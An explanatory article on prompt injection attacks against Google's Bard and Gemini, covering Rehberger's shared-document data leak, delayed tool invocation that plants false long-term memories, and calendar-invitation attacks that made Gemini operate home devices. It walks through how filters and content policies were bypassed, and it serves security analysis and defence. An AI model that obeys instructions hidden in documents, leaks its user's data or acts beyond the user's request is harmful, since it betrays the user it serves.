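# Prompt injection attacks on Google Bard and Gemini extensions, and delayed tool invocation

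## How Bard's extensions let a shared document attack its reader

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads for its user, such as an email or a shared document, and the assistant's language model follows them as if they were legitimate. Google's assistant, first called Bard and then Gemini, has been a target since 2023. Much of the public record comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who helped show that a shared document could make Bard leak the reader's conversation. In February 2025, he used an injection to write false facts into Gemini's long-term memory.

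### What Google connected to Bard

Google launched Bard in 2023 and added extensions on 19 September that year. Extensions are functions that the assistant can call, each tied to another service. In *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, Pinsky (2023) listed Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search. One example was planning a trip to the Grand Canyon, where Bard would find dates in Gmail that suited everyone, then look up flights and hotels in the same conversation. The Workspace extension, named after Google's office suite, covered Gmail, Docs and Drive, so it gave Bard access to the most private material of any extension.

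Pinsky also promised that no human reviewer would see a user's Workspace content and that Google would not use it for advertisements in Bard or to train Bard's model. Google amended the post in October 2026 to say that some of that data can now be used for training if people choose to connect Workspace to other Google services. The promises only cover what Google does with the data, but a good part of any mailbox is written by other people, some of them strangers. Security researchers call content that someone other than the user may have written "untrusted data".

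On 8 February 2024, Google renamed Bard to Gemini, after the family of models that ran it (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*).

### Why a document can steer a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it. The text the model has when it starts a reply is called the chat context. In an assistant like Bard, the context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's earlier messages, the assistant's earlier replies, and any documents or emails an extension has fetched. A conversation turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in response. If an extension fetches a document in the fifth turn, the context then contains both that document and everything the user typed in the first four turns.

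Older kinds of software keep commands and data apart, but language models don't. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with attacks on databases. For years attackers could type a database command into a field on a web page and have the database run it. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from ever interpreting the user's input as a command. A language model can't be protected in the same way, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix the vulnerability completely and should plan for the damage instead.

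Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February of that year, seven months before Bard's extensions arrived. They pointed out that once an application fetches text from elsewhere, an attacker without access to the chat can plant instructions on a web page for someone's assistant to read, or send them by email. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot, for instance to get round its content rules. Greshake and colleagues tested the web page attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page a user had open, and found that instructions on the page worked even when the user could not see them. They also anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read email and have access to personal data.

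Developers wrap each piece of text in the model's context with tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why this works so poorly. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which source the model attributes a piece of text to. To make sure the probes learned only the effect of the tags, they trained them on identical passages of neutral web text wrapped in each kind of tag. They then put tool tags around user messages from 200 real conversations. If the models had relied on the tags, the probes would have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, the probes gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user.

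In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an AI agent had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and varied only the framing around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most. This suggests that a model tends to treat text that reads like a user's request as having the user's authority, wherever the text came from. The four models they probed were all mid-sized and none was Google's, so the account applies to PaLM 2, the model behind Bard, only by analogy. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the same weakness in Google's own product, where attackers can embed instructions in untrusted data that make the model mishandle the user's data or permissions.

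### The confused deputy

An assistant that obeys a stranger's text does little harm if it can only talk. It can do more harm when it holds some of its user's authority, a situation known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code for a machine) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate.

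A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Rehberger applied the idea to chatbots. He has run red teams at Microsoft and Uber, attacking each company's own systems to find weak points, and CCC's *Speaker Profile* lists him as Red Team Director at Electronic Arts. He publishes his findings on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Rehberger's first target of this kind was ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins, which were roughly equivalent to Bard's later extensions. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack in which the victim has ChatGPT open a web page with a browsing plugin. The page contains instructions for ChatGPT to fetch the victim's latest email through a second plugin, made by the automation company Zapier, and summarise it. ChatGPT then adds the summary to the end of a web address that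 the attacker controls and opens that address, which sends the summary to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote about the attack that May in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, calling it the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack on plugins that stole private data. Zapier responded by asking the user to confirm the action. Rehberger noted that the confirmation had to be authenticated, since an attacker could otherwise instruct ChatGPT to click the confirmation link too.

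Rehberger had also found a less noticeable way to get data out without a plugin. If a chatbot displays images, an injection can make it display one whose address contains the user's data. He reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. According to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change.

### The attack on Bard

Embrace The Red's *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* describes how Rehberger got Bard to follow instructions written inside a picture earlier in 2023. That attack had little practical use because the user had to upload the picture. Extensions removed the need for the victim's help. When they launched, Rehberger asked Bard to summarise some of his own YouTube videos that contained instructions, then tried the same with a Google Doc, and Bard followed the instructions. He developed the rest of the attack with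 security researchers Kai Greshake and Joseph Thacker. Singh, in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, puts the time from Google's launch to a working demonstration at less than 24 hours.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes each step of the attack. The attacker writes a Google Doc containing instructions and shares it with the victim, who does not have to agree to receive it. When the victim asks Bard about the document, or asks something that leads Bard to it, the Workspace extension puts the document's text into the chat context. The instructions tell the model to write an image link with words from the conversation at the end of its address. Bard's replies could contain Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, and Bard's web page displayed Markdown image links as images.

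The data leaves in that last step. A web page contains only the addresses of its images, so the browser has to request each file from the server at its address, without the victim clicking on anything. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*, which explains the attack to lay readers and includes Rehberger's comments, stresses that this request is itself a message to a third party. Whoever runs the server sees the full address, including any words Bard has just written into it. Senders of marketing email use the same effect to learn who has opened a message.

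Google had a defence against this. Bard's page came with a Content Security Policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images and other material from. Rehberger's first version failed because the browser refused to load an image from an arbitrary server. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) prints the full policy, which allowed images from any address under google.com, googleusercontent.com, youtube.com and a handful of other domains, nearly all of them Google's.

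The list was safe only if Google controlled everything at the addresses it allowed, but Google also rents out and gives away space under its own domains. Anyone can use Apps Script, a Google service for small programs that automate documents and spreadsheets, to publish a program that runs at an address under script.google.com. Rehberger wrote one that copied any data added to its address into his own Google Doc, and he found a setting that let it answer requests without a login. The browser allowed images from that address, so an image request could carry the stolen text to the program, which saved it in the attacker's document.

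Roni Carta and Justin Gardner found a second hole in the same list that September, without knowing of Rehberger's work. Google Cloud gives its customers' servers addresses under googleusercontent.com, so they rented a server there. Bard then refused every request that mentioned the domain, so they suspected it was filtering the name. They got past this by disguising the name and going through a redirect on google.com. Their attack extracted the text of the latest message in a Gmail inbox, and Google paid them $20,000 plus a bonus of $1,337. By Carta's account, they typed the request into Bard themselves. Their work is therefore good evidence that email could be extracted this way, but the evidence that a stranger's document could trigger the process comes from Rehberger's demonstration.

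Rehberger disguised his instructions to Bard as a legal department's notice to everyone who opened the document. He told Bard to write a link with the first 20 words of the conversation at the right place in the address and the spaces encoded. To get Bard to follow the pattern, he had to add four sample phrases, each followed by the finished link, which other chatbots had not needed. It worked on the tenth try. That is not much of an obstacle, since an attacker can rehearse on his own account and share only the version that works.

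The twenty words taken were the first in the chat, and the victim had typed them before the document came into it. The method did not limit the attacker to twenty. As Second Thoughts points out, an attacker could instead ask for a summary of the most sensitive parts. The demonstration had a narrower reach than the ChatGPT one because it took only what was already in the conversation and did not make Bard search the victim's mailbox for more.

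### What Google fixed

Rehberger reported the flaw to Google's Vulnerability Reward Program on 19 September 2023, the day the extensions launched. On 19 October he asked for an update because he wanted to demonstrate the attack at Ekoparty, a security conference. Google replied that it had fixed the problem and that he was free to present it.

It was unclear to Rehberger how Google had fixed the flaw. The Content Security Policy had not changed, and Bard still displayed images. In Embrace The Red, he inferred that Google had added some filter to stop the model from putting data into an image's address. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, wondered in early November how well this would stand up to variations of the attack. He had reason to, since Carta and Gardner had gotten past what looked like a filter on Bard within days by spelling a domain name differently. Other companies took blunter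 measures. Amazon, for example, stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, when it turned out to leak data through them. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, mentions that case and lists four more Google products in which he found the image flaw: Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab. Companies seem to have repaired the problem product by product rather than fixing its cause.

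If Rehberger was right about the filter, it acted only on the image's address, at the last step of the attack. Bard still read shared documents into the same context as its user's words and still followed instructions in them. Google had known of a milder form of the problem since 22 June 2023, when Rehberger reported that instructions in a Google Doc could make the AI writing features in Docs produce a scam message with a phone number to call. By his account, that issue was still open in December 2024. In November 2023, a few weeks after Google had declared the image attack fixed, he was testing Bard again. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes his use of an email containing instructions for the assistant to call one of its own extensions.

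## Delayed tool invocation, from private documents to long-term memory

In the November 2023 tests, Rehberger found that one injection could trigger four extensions at once. The Flights, Hotels and YouTube extensions ran on an attacker's instructions, for example when Bard analysed an image. The Workspace extension, which unlike the others gives access to personal information, did not. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger inferred that the assistant will not call a sensitive tool in the same turn that untrusted data enters the chat context. He could only observe which tools ran, so Google's actual rule may have been more complicated.

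The block was sensible, because without it a document like the one in the image attack could call the Workspace extension, retrieve the victim's email and leak that too. It prevents this without recognising an injection, because it depends only on where the text came from. Rehberger concluded that Google had anticipated the threat, and noted that other vendors had not yet adopted the approach.

### An instruction that waits

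The block lasts for one turn, but the untrusted text stays in the context for the rest of the chat. When the user sends another message, a new turn begins in which no untrusted data has arrived, so the Workspace extension is available again. Otherwise, users couldn't ask about a second email after reading the first. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in the first email that applies when the user sends the next message. Rehberger called this delayed tool invocation.

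He published a demonstration in 2024. The attacker sends the victim an email that labels its opening as an introduction and a short instruction as the actual content to print. The instruction tells Gemini that when the user makes a new request, it should search the user's Drive for a document about cats and print it in full. When the victim asks Gemini for the email, this instruction enters the chat. Gemini calls no further tool at this point, so there is no tool call to block. When the victim next asks a question, on any subject, Gemini calls the Workspace extension and brings the cat document into the chat.

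Rehberger described planting a trigger as "a rather obvious attack technique". He wanted to find out whether Gemini would make the call in a later turn without the user knowingly authorising it.

A second team later got the same method to work. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. By then Gemini consisted of a main model, the orchestrator, and a set of agents that each handled one service, such as Google Calendar or the home automation service Google Home. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context was private. This should have stopped a malicious calendar entry from reaching another service's tools. But agents had to report their results to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's results included the event titles. The attacker's text therefore entered the orchestrator's context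 as an ordinary answer and stayed there. In the demonstrations, the victim asked about upcoming events and then thanked Gemini, and Gemini opened the apartment's windows or switched on the boiler. The trigger words were "thank you", "thanks", "sure" and "great", so a polite user would probably type one eventually.

### Why the cat document did little harm

Rehberger thought the impact of his demonstration was limited. The cat document appeared in a chat with its owner, who was already entitled to read it. To do damage, an attacker needed a way to get the text out or a tool that could change something. Google had closed the image route the month before, and the extensions could only read. Rehberger still reported the bypass to Google that November. In his post he warned that a new way to leak data, or an extension with "some kind of 'write' capabilities", would make the impact high.

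A year later, Google added a tool that writes to Gemini's long-term memory. According to Google's *Release updates* (2025), from 19 November 2024 subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, could ask Gemini in English to remember their interests and preferences. Google called the stored facts "saved info", and its help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as the user being an English teacher, not owning a car, or always wanting vegetarian recipes. Users can enter these facts on a settings page or ask Gemini in a chat to remember them. In a chat, the model calls the memory tool based on the chat context, some of which an attacker may have written.

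ChatGPT's long-term memory had already proved vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI introduced the feature in May 2024 and did not ask users to confirm new entries. Rehberger found that prompt injections in websites, documents and images could all write to it. He stored instructions there that made ChatGPT secretly send the user's current and later conversations to an attacker.

### The Einstein document, turn by turn

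Rehberger paid for a month of Gemini Advanced to try the same technique on Gemini's long-term memory. He published the result in February 2025, and the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on it dated 11 February, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the same-turn block appeared to cover the memory tool too. A direct instruction in a document to save something would therefore have failed, so Rehberger used delayed tool invocation again.

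In the first turn, the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Nearly all of the document is harmless, but it begins with an instruction about how the summary should end. The user sees an ordinary summary of Einstein's life, followed by a sentence saying that if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no", Gemini should save certain facts to memory. The reply ends with a claim that Gemini knows much more about Einstein and a question about whether the user would like to hear it. The memory tool has not run yet, but the context now contains the condition twice, once in the document and once in Gemini's reply.

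In the second turn, the user types "yes", expecting more about Einstein. That word is the only new text in the context. Gemini calls the memory tool and saves that the user goes by the nickname Wunderwuzzi, is 102 years old, likes ice cream and cookies, and believes the earth is flat. A notice on the screen shows that the tool has run and links to the page of saved info. Rehberger found the entries on that page, then asked Gemini for his age to show that it was using the false memory.

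Why would a model treat that "yes" as consent? A bare "yes" gets its meaning from whatever came before it, and here that was both a question about Einstein and a condition about memory. The user was answering the question. The model, working from the whole context, also had a condition and a user message that fulfilled it. Rehberger's explanation is that Gemini wrongly concludes that the user has explicitly asked for the tool. It probably helps the attacker that the condition now stands in Gemini's own reply, where it reads like an offer the assistant has made. Checking who wrote the latest message would not catch this, since the user wrote it. (Google later added a check that seems to compare the user's reply with what Gemini had just asked, as SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) deduced from testing.)

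The user's reply was not necessarily consent, because "no" was also a trigger. If the instruction worked as written, Gemini would have saved the same false memories when a user declined to hear more about Einstein. Rehberger's post shows only the "yes" case.

### Why a false memory outlasts the chat

An injection that lives only in the chat context is gone when the user starts a new chat. Saved info is stored separately, and Gemini brings it into later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this as two formulas. If M is the store of memories and U is the user's input, including any attached document, then the store after the session is

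M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where W stands for whatever the assistant decides to write down. In a later session with a new input U′, the reply is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R picks out the relevant memories and G generates the answer. The malicious document is part of U, which appears only in the first formula. The user can delete the document and never open that chat again, and the later reply will still depend on it through M′.

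For such an attack to have an effect, the assistant must write the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately, which Rehberger's demonstrations did not do. They created 700 pairs, each combining a false memory with a document such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, and used the same template for the injected text. GPT-5.5 wrote the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, writing only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change how the assistant used its tools. After retrieving a false memory, assistants took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of the tests that involved tools, depending on the model.

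None of those figures is for Gemini, and they come from a well-prepared attacker, who used one language model to propose versions of the template and a second to read the failures and suggest improvements. The assistants also wrote the memory while processing the document, without waiting for a reply. The figures are therefore good evidence of what happens once false information is in memory, but provide little evidence of how often a delayed instruction gets it there.

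The memories Rehberger stored were fairly silly, and a user told that they were 102 would notice the mistake. A subtler entry could do more harm. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a stored instruction to always recommend a particular investment on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Google intended the feature to hold standing instructions as well as facts, as its own example of vegetarian recipes shows.

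### How much the demonstrations prove

Rehberger's 2024 and 2025 posts each present one successful scenario with a video. He did not publish how many attempts either attack took or how often it succeeded, and the model's output varies from one run to the next.

Some evidence on memory points the other way. Nassi and colleagues discussed memory poisoning in their paper but did not demonstrate it, because an earlier blog post already had. But SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later wrote that delayed invocation, which had triggered every other kind of tool in that research, had not got Gemini to save anything to long-term memory. SafeBreach suspected that the long-term features had a stricter check. The team reported its findings to Google on 22 February 2025, less than two weeks after the date of the OECD entry. Google may have tightened the memory tool by then, or a calendar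 title may work less well than an uploaded document. Rehberger is the only source of evidence that plain delayed invocation could write to Gemini's memory.

The victim also has several chances to notice. The planted condition is visible near the end of the summary, just above the question, though not everyone will read that far if the summary is long. The user then has to reply with one of the right words. Gemini shows a notice when it writes the memory, and the user can later read and delete the entry on a settings page. According to Google's help page, Gemini usually lists "Your saved info" among the sources of a reply that draws on it, though the label is sometimes wrong. Rehberger called the attack partly social engineering, since it manipulates the person as well as the software. He didn't think it would be hard to get someone to continue a conversation, and he expected planted text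 to become harder to spot as models handle longer contexts and write longer replies.

Google rated the likelihood and impact of the attack as low. Few people were exposed at first, because only paying subscribers had the memory feature. Google opened document upload to all Gemini users on 20 February 2025, and on 13 March it began extending memory to non-subscribers in more than 40 languages, though not to Workspace or Education accounts.

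### Two rules compared

Rehberger recommended that users review their saved info regularly, take care with documents from untrusted sources and look out for the notice. He also recommended that Google require explicit confirmation before Gemini stores a new memory, and that every sensitive tool call require the user's confirmation once untrusted data has entered the chat context.

That last recommendation differs from the same-turn block mainly in how far back it looks. Let U(t) be true if untrusted data entered the context in turn t, and suppose the model wants to call a sensitive tool in turn n:

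- **Same-turn block:** refuse the call if U(n).
- **Whole-chat confirmation:** ask the user first if U(1) or U(2) or … or U(n).

In the Einstein attack, U(1) is true because the document arrives in the first turn, and U(2) is false because the second turn adds only the user's "yes".

| When the model tries to save a memory | Same-turn block | Whole-chat confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, while summarising the document | Refuses | Asks the user |
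| Turn 2, after the user replies "yes" | Allows | Asks the user |
| A new chat, with the false memory loaded | Allows | Allows |

Whole-chat confirmation catches the attack in the second row if the application shows the user what action it is about to take and with what data, as Rehberger had earlier advised. The user's "yes" in the chat was not a safeguard because the attacker had written the question. With proper confirmation, someone who only wanted to hear more about Einstein would see an entry about a flat earth and have a good reason to refuse. In the first row, the same-turn block is safer because a careless click can't override it. Google could keep the block for the turn in which the data arrives and add confirmation for the turns after it.

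Checking the whole chat for untrusted data would trigger too many confirmations, because people use Gemini to read their email. If a user starts by asking for a summary of the inbox, the context contains untrusted data from the first turn, and every later sensitive call would require confirmation, however harmless. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, call this "label creep", because anything in the history could in theory have influenced the next tool call, so all of it is treated as suspect. They warn that users who face constant confirmations will approve them without reading or give up on the product. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also warns that cautious tracking can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic ways to stop treating data as suspect.

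Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the protection while asking the user less often. Their system identifies the parts of the history that the next call depends on, hides the rest from the model, and asks the user only when it cannot establish that the call is safe. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks against agents that use tools, it stopped every targeted attack, and task performance fell by about 2 per cent. The Einstein attack should be an easy case for such a system, because everything Gemini saved came from the document.

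*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a stricter system, in which a model may not take consequential actions while its context contains untrusted data. So that the assistant can still act, the system stores untrusted tool results outside the context of the model that makes the decisions. A second model, which has no tools, can read them and return answers in a fixed format. With suitable policies, this system also stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Delayed invocation depends on the attacker's words staying in the context of the model that calls the tools, and this system keeps them out of that context.

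The last row of the table is still a problem for any rule that resets with each chat. No document has arrived in the new chat, so neither condition is met, yet the context contains a false memory that the attacker wrote. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agents after the fact, describes the general problem that untrusted text can influence a tool call through something the agent stored in an earlier session. To close the gap, Gemini would have to record where each memory came from and treat any memory from a stranger's document as untrusted data whenever it is loaded.

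## How Google rated the reports

Google fixed the Bard image leak within a month of Rehberger's report. It showed less urgency about his other findings.

### Reports that changed nothing in the account

The earliest of these reports concerned the AI writing features in Google Docs, where a hidden instruction could replace a summary with a scam message. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features*. Rehberger thought the impact was probably limited at that point. Avram Piltch repeated the attack for Tom's Hardware's *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks* and found that the same instruction in the same document could fail as often as it worked. Once, the output included a warning not to call the phone number it gave. A Google spokesperson told Piltch that the output was text that could not run as a program or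 send data out of the document, "and thus can't harm a user's security".

That describes the software fairly, but the scam targets the reader, who may call the number. HiddenLayer, a security company, later reported several injections against Gemini in Google's office suite, and Google closed those reports with the same words.

On 26 October 2023, Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports to its Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), which pays outsiders who find flaws. An injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the state of the victim's account or assets. It also qualified if it reached a tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect the victim. Getting a product to write misleading text in one's own session did not qualify. The Docs attack does not fit that exclusion exactly, because a stranger caused the misleading text. But it changed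 nothing in the account, so it would probably have failed under these criteria too.

Rehberger reported delayed tool invocation the following month. His demonstration also fit the criteria poorly, because it only brought the cat document into the chat and did not alter anything or inform a decision. Google confirmed it was tracking the issue. When Rehberger published the technique on Embrace The Red in 2024, he wrote that it was still unclear how Google planned to address the problem. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory* says Google went no further because the image fix had left no known way to get the data out. This is Techzine's interpretation, not a statement from Google, but it is consistent with criteria that depend on what an injection achieves.

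### Low likelihood, low impact

The memory attack, which Rehberger reported in December 2024, did change the victim's account. The planted condition and the save notice both appeared on screen, so it is debatable whether the attack was invisible. Google assessed it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Embrace The Red reports that, according to the ticket, the product team might fix it anyway.

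Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports until October 2025, give the example of an app that lets people import their contacts to find friends. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer could use it to build a large database of users. Google thinks such features should often stay, with protections against exploitation "at scale". Its reviewers rate both the probability and the impact of an attack as high, medium or low. Eight of the nine combinations earn between $100 and $13,337, while a report rated low on both earns only a credit in Google's hall of fame.

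Google explained the rating in a statement to the news site Ars Technica, quoted in Fudzilla's *Researcher gives Google Gemini dementia* (2025). Google rated the probability as low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the injected material. It rated the impact as low because memory has "a limited impact on a user session". Google added that the attack was not a "scalable, specific vector of abuse".

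Rehberger disagreed about the impact. He compared the attack to memory corruption in ordinary computers, which he called "pretty bad", and said that a corrupted assistant might withhold information, refuse to discuss certain topics or spread misinformation. He argued that such attacks, even if rare, could do significant harm to their victims. He conceded that users see a notice, but he expected many to ignore it.

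Google has a reasonable case on likelihood. Under its rules, reviewers consider what an attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. Here the victim had to take two steps and had chances to spot the problem. But the word "tricking" makes the first step sound harder than it is, because people use Gemini to summarise documents that others wrote. Even "no" was on the list of trigger words for the second step. A medium rating would also have been defensible, and it is hard to say which is right without a published success rate.

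The arguments about whether the attack scales are mixed. An attacker can send one document to thousands of people, but each of them has to upload it, and only paying subscribers had the memory feature at the time. Many false memories would also have to be tailored to the victim to be useful, although an instruction to recommend a particular investment would work on anyone.

Google's reason for rating the impact low is the weakest of the three. Saved info is meant to affect later sessions, so its impact shouldn't be judged on a single session. Google may have meant that a false fact makes little difference each time, which is plausible for an entry about ice cream. But when Pulipaka and colleagues tested other assistants, those that retrieved a false memory took the attacker's chosen action in most of the tests involving tools.

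Google and Rehberger disagreed partly because they meant different things by "impact". Google's rules define it by both the potential harm to users and "the size of the user-base at risk", while Rehberger was talking about the harm to one victim. An attack can seriously harm one person and still get a low rating from a programme that has to rank thousands of possible abuses. By Google's definition, though, the rating should have been due for review within months, because Google began giving memory to non-subscribers in March 2025, putting more users at risk.

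### The same trigger with other tools

In February 2025, two months after the memory report, Nassi and colleagues sent Google the study *Invitation Is All You Need!*, which used a delayed trigger to invoke many more tools. They assessed 14 scenarios, with injections delivered through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In some, Gemini only produced text, such as abuse read aloud to the user or a promotion for a Kickstarter project. In others, it deleted calendar events or operated the windows, boiler and lights in an apartment. On Android phones it could also open other apps, which let the researchers locate a victim from the phone's internet address and stream their video through Zoom.

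Not all 14 were separate demonstrations. Rehberger had already shown the false memories, and the researchers say attackers could use the other parts to build a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts.

One demonstration brought back the kind of leak that Google had closed in 2023. An invitation made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the victim's meetings, and a second invitation made Gemini open that address when the user said thanks. The phone's browser then sent the titles to the researchers' server, much as an image request had done in Bard. Gemini now had a new way to leak data and tools that could change things, both of which Rehberger had warned about in 2024.

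To score the threats, Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each marked from 0 to 3, with higher marks for easier attacks. A typical attack in the study gets these marks:

- **Equipment:** 3, because an ordinary laptop is enough.
- **Expertise:** 2, for someone with the skills of a computing graduate.
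- **Window of opportunity:** 3, because the attacker can strike at any time.
- **Knowledge:** 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address.
- **Preparation time:** 3, for less than a day.
- **User interaction:** 2, because the victim only has to make a common request, such as asking about upcoming meetings.

The likelihood is therefore

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Phishing is the one exception in the study. It gets 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in personal details, which brings the average down to 2.17, or "likely".

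A rating of "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt, since none of the six factors measures how often the injection works or whether the victim notices it. The score also depends on the invitation reaching the victim's calendar, which some users' settings prevent when the sender is a stranger. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default setting, and that the victim would know some attackers, such as a spouse or a boss. Taking one point off any one factor would lower the typical score to 2.33, or "likely". No threat rated high or critical would drop below high, because their matrix gives every threat of moderate or worse impact at least a high risk whether it is "likely" or "very likely".

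The differences in risk therefore come almost entirely from impact, which is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. These five threats all have the same "very likely" score:

| What Gemini does | Impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a false memory | Minor or negligible | Low |
| Deletes a calendar event | Minor | Medium |
| Switches on the boiler | Moderate | High |
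| Leaks meeting titles | Severe | Very high |
| Opens the windows | Critical | Critical |

The boiler and window attacks differ mainly in the command that reaches Google Home. Nassi and colleagues rated the boiler attack's effect on the user's surroundings as moderate, and added a minor financial cost because someone who is away might not notice for days. They rated the window attack as severe for safety, because an open window lets a burglar in, and critical for privacy, because it lets someone photograph the resident at home.

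The paper rates the impact of false memories inconsistently, as minor in the text but negligible in the summary table. On its matrix, a very likely threat with minor impact is rated medium, and only negligible impact gives the low rating that the paper reports. Medium looks like the better reading, because the paper's own scale uses being shown disinformation as an example of minor impact. Even so, false memories rank near the bottom. Nassi and colleagues wanted to show that the industry underestimates these attacks, but they came close to Google's view of the impact of false memories and disagreed sharply with Google about likelihood.

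Google's low/low rating therefore applies only to delayed invocation used with the memory tool as it was in December 2024. The rating is a poor guide to the danger of the technique itself, which rises whenever Google connects a more powerful tool. A programme that rates each report by the harm it demonstrates will tend to underrate such a technique until someone shows it working with a more dangerous tool.

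According to the study's headline figure, 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The text lists ten such threats out of 14, or 71 per cent. Counting video streaming twice, as the summary table does, gives 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. Nassi and colleagues also gave the total as 15 in a talk abstract.

They then estimated how far a combination of defences would reduce the risk. An attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of Google's safeguards and several months of preparation. The likelihood would fall to

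(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and no threat would rate above medium. These marks are the researchers' judgement of how hard an attack would become, not the result of testing one. If any one factor were a point higher, the score would be 1.33, "moderately likely", and the critical-impact threats would be back at high.

### Google's response and the 2025 reward rules

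Google asked Nassi and colleagues to wait 90 days before publishing while it developed and deployed defences, and met them by video on 6 March 2025. In June it sent a statement for the paper describing a "focused, high-priority effort" to speed up its mitigations. In the longer version of the statement, Google mentioned several dedicated teams and "accelerating mitigations already in progress" ahead of the coordinated disclosure. By Google's account, the study sped up work that had already begun. The approaching publication and the seriousness of the attacks may both have added to the urgency.

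The statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had given Google videos of their attacks working on their own accounts. It also calls the work "a novel prompt injection attack", 19 months after Rehberger reported the delayed trigger. Google gave no likelihood or impact rating for the study, so its verdict can't be compared directly with the rating of low likelihood and low impact. The statement does not mention Rehberger's reports, and there is no evidence that they prompted the effort.

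Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains that in October 2025 the company moved AI reports from the abuse programme to a dedicated AI VRP with a single set of reward tables. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but attacks that modify a victim's account, leak sensitive data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment are in scope. These rules are consistent if Google pays for an injection's effects rather than the injection itself. Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo write in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* that the programme covers data leaks and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection.

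The top base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app. Bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The Einstein attack now fits a named category, persistent manipulation, and opening someone's windows would presumably count as a rogue action. The cat document still doesn't qualify, because no data leaves the account and nothing in it changes. The scam message in Docs doesn't qualify either, because phishing counts only when an attacker can plant persistent web code that reaches other users on a Google-branded site.

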